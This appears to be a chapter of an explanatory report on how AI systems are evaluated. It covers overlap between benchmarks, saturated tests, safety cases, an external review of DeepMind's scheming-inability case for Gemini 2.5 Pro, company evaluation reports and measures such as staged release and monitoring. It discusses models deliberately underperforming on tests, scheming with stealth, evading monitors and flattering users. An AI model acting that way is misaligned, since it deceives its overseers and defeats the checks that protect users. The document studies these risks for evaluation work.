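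Ren, Basart and colleagues ran an early test of this for safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense, and found the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation, so they used it as a measure of each model's general capability and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks.

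| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

In every row, a higher score means a safer model. A developer could have improved its scores on the first two benchmarks just by training a larger model, and Ren and colleagues warned that companies could present such gains as progress on safety. In the last two rows, the more capable models did worse, which ten benchmarks like ETHICS would not have shown.

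These models are now old, but later analyses have also found strong correlations. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports a typical rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single combination of scores captured about half the variation between models. A second, much weaker pattern separated models that were good at operating computers from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Several Claude models were at the computer-use end, which explains the title.

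Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed a July 2026 leaderboard of 12 benchmarks. The average rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.79, across 96 model versions and settings that had been tested on all 12. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or the use of tools. These four did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, although buyers might expect them to measure something that exam questions don't.

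In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) estimated how many different things a set of scores measures. They applied the formula for the effective number of situations in a suite to the share of the variation between models that each pattern in the scores explains. For a well-known leaderboard with 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the result could have ranged from 1, if one pattern explained all the variation, to 6. It was 1.7.

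Test labels were a poor guide to this number. The benchmark MMLU-Pro has questions in 14 subjects, from biology to economics, but the 14 subject scores had an effective number of only 1.1. By the same measure, 100 programming tasks that used one software library were almost as varied as 100 that used seven. A designer who adds rows to a grid may therefore be adding mostly new labels rather than new kinds of test.

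Overlap matters most when suites share the same errors. Suppose 50 suites all try to measure a model's honesty, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 with one another. The formula for reworded conversations also applies here:

50 / (1 + 49 × 0.6) ≈ 1.6

The average of all 50 therefore carries as much information as fewer than two independent suites. A thousand suites would be worth only 1.7.

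### Why correlated scores don't prove overlap

The published correlations are between scores, not errors, and two accurate tests of different things can also have correlated scores. Suppose three email assistants fail on 2, 10 and 25 of 100 refund conversations, and on 4, 20 and 50 of 100 long threads. The scores are perfectly correlated, so a buyer who only wants to know which assistant is best could run either suite. But staff repairing an assistant need both, because they can't learn from refund conversations that it ignores questions in long threads.

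Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes how abilities are correlated, not simply how many there are. People good at arithmetic also tend to have large vocabularies, but an arithmetic test can't show which words someone doesn't know.

Correlations also depend on which models the researchers compare. Epoch AI points out that a wide range of release dates makes benchmarks look more alike, because a model from 2026 will beat one from 2020 on almost any benchmark. In Zhu's data, the main pattern accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, that share fell to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to show that the fall was real.

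Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general pattern. One underlying ability may improve a model at everything, or developers may be working on many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. The scores would look much the same either way, but in the second case, good results on 20 benchmarks would be weak evidence about a skill that no developer had worked on.

A low correlation doesn't prove that a suite adds coverage, either. If a grader assigned scores at random, the scores would be uncorrelated with those from every other benchmark but would contain no information about the models.

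### New suites that replace old ones

Counting published suites also overstates coverage because many replace tests that have become too easy for models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of problems in a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model solved about 5% of the problems in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% about 14 months later.

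The two figures come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Faulty problems may have held down the early scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the early model had solved all of them but been marked wrong, its corrected score would have been only about 47%.

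Faults can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and uses automatic tests to check whether a model's solution works. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A correct solution could therefore fail on about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as an example of scores that level off because of the test and not because models have stopped improving.

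METR has a similar problem at the top of its scale. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR will need longer tasks just to keep measuring the same thing as models improve.

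Akhtar and colleagues tried to find out how common this is. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has achieved. Their index takes the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divides it by the gap's standard error (its likely size from chance alone) to get R, and calculates

exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

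That figure depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, which treats a benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on that benchmark and the fifth best 91%, the index is 0.94. With the full 10,000 questions, the same gap would be about 2.5 standard errors and the index would be close to zero. When they recalculated the index with the full question counts, fewer than one in five benchmarks stayed in the same band of saturation, although the benchmarks' order changed little. The index is therefore safer for comparing benchmarks than for estimating what share of them are saturated.

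Keeping the test questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

If researchers publish ten suites in a year while eight suites become too easy to separate the best models, the published list grows by ten, but the number that can still separate those models grows by only two. The replacements may also test something new, since harder problems can expose failures that earlier models never got far enough to make.

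### What extra suites can catch

A second check can still be useful when it shares blind spots with the first. In Knight and Leveson's data, about 16,500 tests had at least one program fail, and on 92% of those only one program failed. A single poor program accounted for about half of all the failures. Failures coincided far more often than they would have if the programs had failed independently, but when one program failed, another would usually have given the right answer.

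AI testers who use different methods also find different failures. For example, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran both ordinary audits and more realistic ones, and each kind revealed a problem that the other did not.

Two suites that test for the same failure can still be useful. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) notes that a redundant benchmark may be a good representative of an ability that several benchmarks measure. A developer could run that one often and the others occasionally. If two suites that normally agree suddenly give different results, the developer should check whether one has a faulty grader.

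Old suites can also detect faults that return after being fixed. Suppose the email firm repairs the fault that disclosed customers' data, and the next 20 versions of its assistant pass all 100 conversations about disclosure. Because every version gets the same score, those conversations don't help distinguish the versions, and a manager might delete them as redundant. If the fault then returns when the firm switches to a new language model, the old conversations would reveal it with only 100 replies. A benchmark that can no longer rank the best models may still be worth running for this reason.

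### Showing that a new suite adds something

Zhu proposes two tests for claims that a new benchmark measures something distinct. Both need only the scores and release dates that a leaderboard already publishes.

The first test adjusts every benchmark for release date and checks whether the new one still follows the general pattern. The second test hides the new benchmark's scores and tries to predict them from the other benchmarks, once using an average and once using several patterns. If the several patterns predict better, the new benchmark shares something with the others that the average leaves out. In Zhu's view, a benchmark that fails both tests is measuring general progress again.

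The two tests gave different results for the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use. These benchmarks failed the first test, but in the second, several patterns explained 81% of the variation in their scores, while the average explained 77%. This advantage disappeared with some other prediction methods. It also appeared for the benchmarks of academic knowledge, so it doesn't show that benchmarks of paid work add anything special.

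A simpler check is to remove one benchmark and recalculate the effective number. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the six-benchmark leaderboard, the effective number changed by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, changed it by 0.30.

All these methods compare models, so they are most useful to people who rank models. A developer who cares about failure coverage should count failures directly. Suppose the firm's outsiders write 500 conversations and find six types of failure that no earlier suite had exposed. Any 500 new conversations might have exposed some of these, so the staff should also write 500 more by their old method. If those reveal only one new type, the outsiders' approach has probably added coverage. If they reveal five, most of the gain came from running more tests. The same people should sort the failures from both sets into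 types, without knowing which set each failure came from.

The firm can also use planted faults to compare suites. If it has 20 planted faults that all its existing suites miss, and the new suite catches eight of them, the new suite adds coverage, at least for faults of that kind.

Failures in actual use are better evidence, because nobody had to think of them beforehand. Suppose customers reported ten types of failure last year that every suite had missed. The firm could withhold the complaints until the outsiders had finished writing their suite, and then run it on the versions of the assistant that had failed. If it exposes four of the ten, it catches failures that matter to customers and that the older suites missed. The complaints would leave out anything customers hadn't noticed, such as the slightly curt replies to people with foreign names.

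## Arguing that the testing was sufficient

Even after the firm finds a suite that catches new failures, its staff must eventually stop testing and explain why the results justify a launch. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out this reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some AI developers and government institutes now want to use safety cases too.

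### The parts of a safety case

The email firm's safety case for one type of failure might look like this:

- **Claim.** The assistant will not send one customer's data to another when it answers single short emails.
- **Argument.** The assistant can disclose only what it can read, and the software shows it only the sender's own orders.
- **Evidence.** An engineer has inspected the software, and 1,000 test conversations produced no disclosure.
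- **Recorded doubts.** Two customers may share an email address, or the software may confuse two similar addresses.

The inspection supports a conclusion about untested emails, because the software selects orders the same way for every email. The tests then check that the software behaves as the engineer expects.

Safety engineers call the recorded doubts *defeaters*, because any of them could defeat the argument. The firm can resolve a doubt with more evidence, or explain why it accepts the remaining risk. It can't be sure that it has recorded every doubt, since people write this list too. But an outsider who reads the argument can see what it depends on and add doubts of her own, which is much harder to do from a pass rate alone.

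### Assumptions behind a finding of "not dangerous"

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind such claims. Evaluators usually think of ways a model could cause harm, design simpler *proxy tasks* to stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the model to do them. If it can't, the developer treats it as safe to release. That conclusion rests on three assumptions.

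A developer who argues that its testing was sufficient must assume that it has thought of every route to serious harm. Experts on weapons or computer crime can provide some evidence of this, as can two teams that independently list nearly the same routes. But a route that nobody listed will not be tested, so test results cannot show that the list is complete. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could justify this assumption more easily for misuse than for a model acting on its own.

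The proxy task must also be a necessary step towards the dangerous one. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could break into a company's network, and they test whether it can find flaws in the company's software. A model that fails might still get in by persuading an employee to reveal a password. Evaluators can study past break-ins and ask specialists whether anyone has succeeded without the tested skill. Running the proxy task again wouldn't answer this question, because the score measures only how well the model does that task.

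Finally, the argument assumes that the evaluators brought out what the model can do. As evidence, they can show that its scores stopped rising as they tried harder, or that their methods recovered abilities other researchers had trained a model to hide. But a better method may still exist, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify this assumption for models acting on their own.

Developers also want to know whether their next model will be dangerous, and Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions needed to predict this. Several of them apply the same points to future threats and to *precursors*, the simpler abilities that serve as early warnings. Another concerns timing. Suppose a dangerous ability takes three times as much computing power to train as its precursor. A developer who tests every time computing power doubles will see the precursor first, but one who tests at every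 fourfold increase may find both at once. Nobody has a method for predicting how large the gap between a precursor and the dangerous ability will be, or whether there will be one.

They are more hopeful about tracking what goes into a model, such as its data and training methods, because regulators could require developers to report this. A record of accurate forecasts based on that information could justify trusting later ones. No such record existed in 2024, and there may be few generations of models left in which to build one.

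Under Barnett and Thiergart's proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and reasons, outside experts would review them, and regulators could halt development of a high-risk system if the reasons were inadequate. A developer could object that this amounts to a ban for now, since they think nobody can justify several of the assumptions for autonomous systems. But requiring developers to publish would be useful even if regulators couldn't halt development, because outsiders can hardly challenge unstated assumptions.

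### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They say that arguing from inability let DeepMind avoid the harder problem of proving that the model was aligned.

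The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both *stealth* at the level of the best humans and basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowing facts about its own deployment and using them to get things done.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing the model with an employee. It reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill at hiding what it does. DeepMind ran five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness to support the second premise.

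The argument requires the model to lack only one of the two abilities, so it can still hold if the developer is wrong about the other. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But a model that deliberately underperformed on the tests could make both judgements wrong at once. Neither set of tests supports the first premise, that severe harm requires both abilities.

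The reviewers called the evaluations thoughtful and commended DeepMind for releasing them for others to use. They also found the case more explicit than most public safety justifications about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weak points.

### What the reviewers found

The six reviewers each worked on the case about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. To counter the bias of people defending their own work, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

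The reviewers had trouble establishing what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. DeepMind's safety framework covered misuse, AI research and misalignment as separate risks. The reviewers pointed out that the framework omits combinations of these risks, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. It was also unclear whether the case covered harm from ordinary mistakes.

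To challenge the first premise, Barrett and colleagues looked for cases of severe harm that had not required exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues concluded that access to a critical system and a failure of ordinary checks can be enough to cause severe harm.

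The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' threshold. Both cases were also accidents, and a model that caused such damage on purpose would need some stealth to make the change look like honest work. But it might need less stealth than the best humans have, so the CrowdStrike case still weakens DeepMind's premise. DeepMind could answer by showing that its checks would stop such a change, but the reviewers found no detailed description of those checks.

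The 11 tests of situational awareness covered few distinct situations. In nine of them, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish its task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved a broken tool and the other involved information in log files. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests, but the formula for the effective number of situations gives 1.5 because it also accounts for how unevenly the tests divide.

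The number of independent tests strongly affects the conclusion. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail any one test 90% of the time, and a model with it would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because it handles tools badly. An observer who starts undecided and sees 11 independent failures should be 99% sure that the model lacks awareness. If the 11 failures are worth only three independent ones, she should be 77% sure. These figures are invented. The reviewers declined to publish their own estimates, which they considered too subjective.

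The reviewers thought that two of the five stealth tests, one on covering tracks and one on evading a monitor, provided real support. In another, on influencing human decisions, current models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection. Overall, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities in DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in actual use.

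One reason was that DeepMind had mainly tested the model by itself. The reviewers described a realistic deployment with 11 parts, including memory, tools, monitors and human overseers, and said the tests assessed only the language model. The other parts might make up for an ability the model lacks. For example, its instructions might include where it is running, so it would need less situational awareness to cause harm. The reviewers therefore recommended showing that the model lacks both abilities, not just one.

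The case also needed to justify how long it would remain valid. DeepMind had limited it to immediate successors within four months, but the reviewers considered this limit informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. The case depends on models lacking situational awareness, which developers have a commercial reason to improve because it makes models more useful. The review took three months, so even if it had begun on the day of publication, only one month would have remained to act on its findings.

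DeepMind had itself raised many of these doubts, including that models might deliberately underperform, that the tests might be too specific, and that people might oversee AI agents less closely than employees, but it thought the case would still hold in the near future. DeepMind also clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft of the review. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

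The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or published it as research. If it was research, the missing definitions and risk estimates matter less, but the narrow tests and the CrowdStrike example still matter. The reviewers said the gaps reflected the state of the field and were not unique to DeepMind.

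They also held that behavioural tests alone can't support such a high-stakes decision, partly because safety engineers often require failure rates near one in a billion. They wanted evidence about the organisation as well, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing, how it protects the test software from tampering, and who has authority to stop a release.

### Evaluation reports without an argument

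Most evaluation reports don't attempt a full safety case. Critics argued in 2025 that reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to support the companies' claims, because they gave results without explaining why those results indicated safety. For example, OpenAI published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its o3 model. The model did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not explain why it thought o3 could not yet do so.

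The critics also doubted that the companies' tests had shown all that their models could do. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic's testers got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, but METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The testing method affected the score far more than the change of model did.

A company may have good reasons for its conclusion that it hasn't published. For example, high scores on knowledge questions may not mean that a model can give a novice practical help. The company may also withhold some details because they could be useful to attackers. But it could still say which result would have changed its conclusion.

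Two system cards from 2026 show progress and a remaining gap. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra explains what its "Critical" rating means and includes a warning about clean results. Showing that a model *has* a dangerous ability also takes less argument than showing that it lacks one, because it doesn't depend on complete tests. If the critic of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is right about how the card treats test awareness, readers can't tell how much to discount its reassuring findings. Two cards are too few to judge the whole industry, but AI companies told NPR in September 2026 that evaluation methods are still much too weak to guarantee that a model will do what people want.

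Pressure to launch may also affect what a system card contains. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical company that planned ten trials of a test, lost three to technical faults and reported only five because everyone wanted to release the model. If the model had shown a dangerous ability in two of the seven valid trials, the company could have reported five trials with no successes. The post proposes that outside organisations run the tests in system cards using a standard method. That would make such selection harder, though the outside organisations could still leave out the same risks.

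The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. "Entirely" seems too strong because government institutes also test models, though they depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

### Why access is not yet evidence

Companies have begun to allow embedded evaluators, but access alone does not show whether a company's models are safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure that this access produces useful results.

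Suppose a company claims that a monitor watches every AI agent its staff use. An evaluator who checks only the company's list of monitored agents will find a monitor for each one, even if the claim is false. A better check would start from a source independent of that list, such as records of which computers have run the model. If those records show 200 agents and three have no monitor, the claim is false. If all 200 have monitors, that is some evidence for the claim, though how strong it is depends on whether an agent could have run without leaving a record.

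Apollo Research proposes organising embedded evaluations around specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. The company and the evaluator can then agree in advance what would count against a claim. But an evaluator might confirm every claim on a company's list while the main danger lies elsewhere. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most consequential ways in which AI causes harm.

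Evaluators also need enough access to do their work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often receive limited access to models, little information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. A four-day check with few documents is a weak test of a claim, so an evaluator should report what she could examine along with what she found.

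### Relying less on complete tests

A developer can also reduce the harm from whatever its tests missed. Four common measures do this in different ways.

| Measure | What it limits | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower claims | The situations in which people rely on the system | It can keep the system out of other situations |
| Staged release | How many people a failure affects at first | Early users resemble later ones |
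| Monitoring in use | How long a failure continues | Somebody will recognise it in time |
| Expiry dates | How long people rely on old results | It will notice changes that matter sooner |

According to Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), companies often test narrow tasks and then make sweeping claims. The email firm could avoid this by claiming only that its assistant handles single short emails in English, which make up 55% of its mail. The narrower claim protects customers only if the firm also sends the other 450,000 conversations a day to people. If the sorting software sends 1% of those to the assistant by mistake, the assistant will still answer 4,500 conversations a day of a kind that nobody tested.

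In a staged release, the firm might give the assistant 1% of the mail on the first day, or 10,000 conversations. A fault that affects one conversation in 5,000 has an 86% chance of appearing, and would affect two customers on average, compared with 200 a day after a full launch. A fault that affects one in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing. Staff must also recognise the fault when they see it. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before launching it, but those users liked the flattery. Some releases can't happen in stages, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

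Monitoring continues after the full launch, so it can catch rarer faults and new uses. The longer a fault goes unrepaired, the more customers it affects. If the firm takes three days to notice and repair the fault that affects one conversation in 5,000, about 600 customers will have received bad replies. The firm can apologise and correct most of those replies. Monitoring that detects harm afterwards is much less useful against a failure that does irreversible damage the first time, such as help with a weapon. A monitor that checks each reply before it is sent could prevent that damage, but only if it detects the danger.

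An expiry date forces the developer to make its argument again. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A date alone isn't enough, because a model or its uses may change the day after a report. Barrett and colleagues therefore ask developers to name events that would reopen a safety case, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a new group of users. The email firm, for example, should stop relying on the old results as soon as business customers arrive, even if the report hasn't expired.

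A developer often decides how strictly to apply these measures based on its own tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS, warns that if a test misses a dangerous ability, the developer may also monitor the model too little and restrict access too loosely. The gap in the tests would then weaken the measures meant to protect against it. To avoid this, the email firm could set a minimum level of monitoring and restriction before it sees any scores, and keep to it even if the assistant passes every test. For example, it could limit the assistant to 1% of the mail for a week and have staff read every reply.
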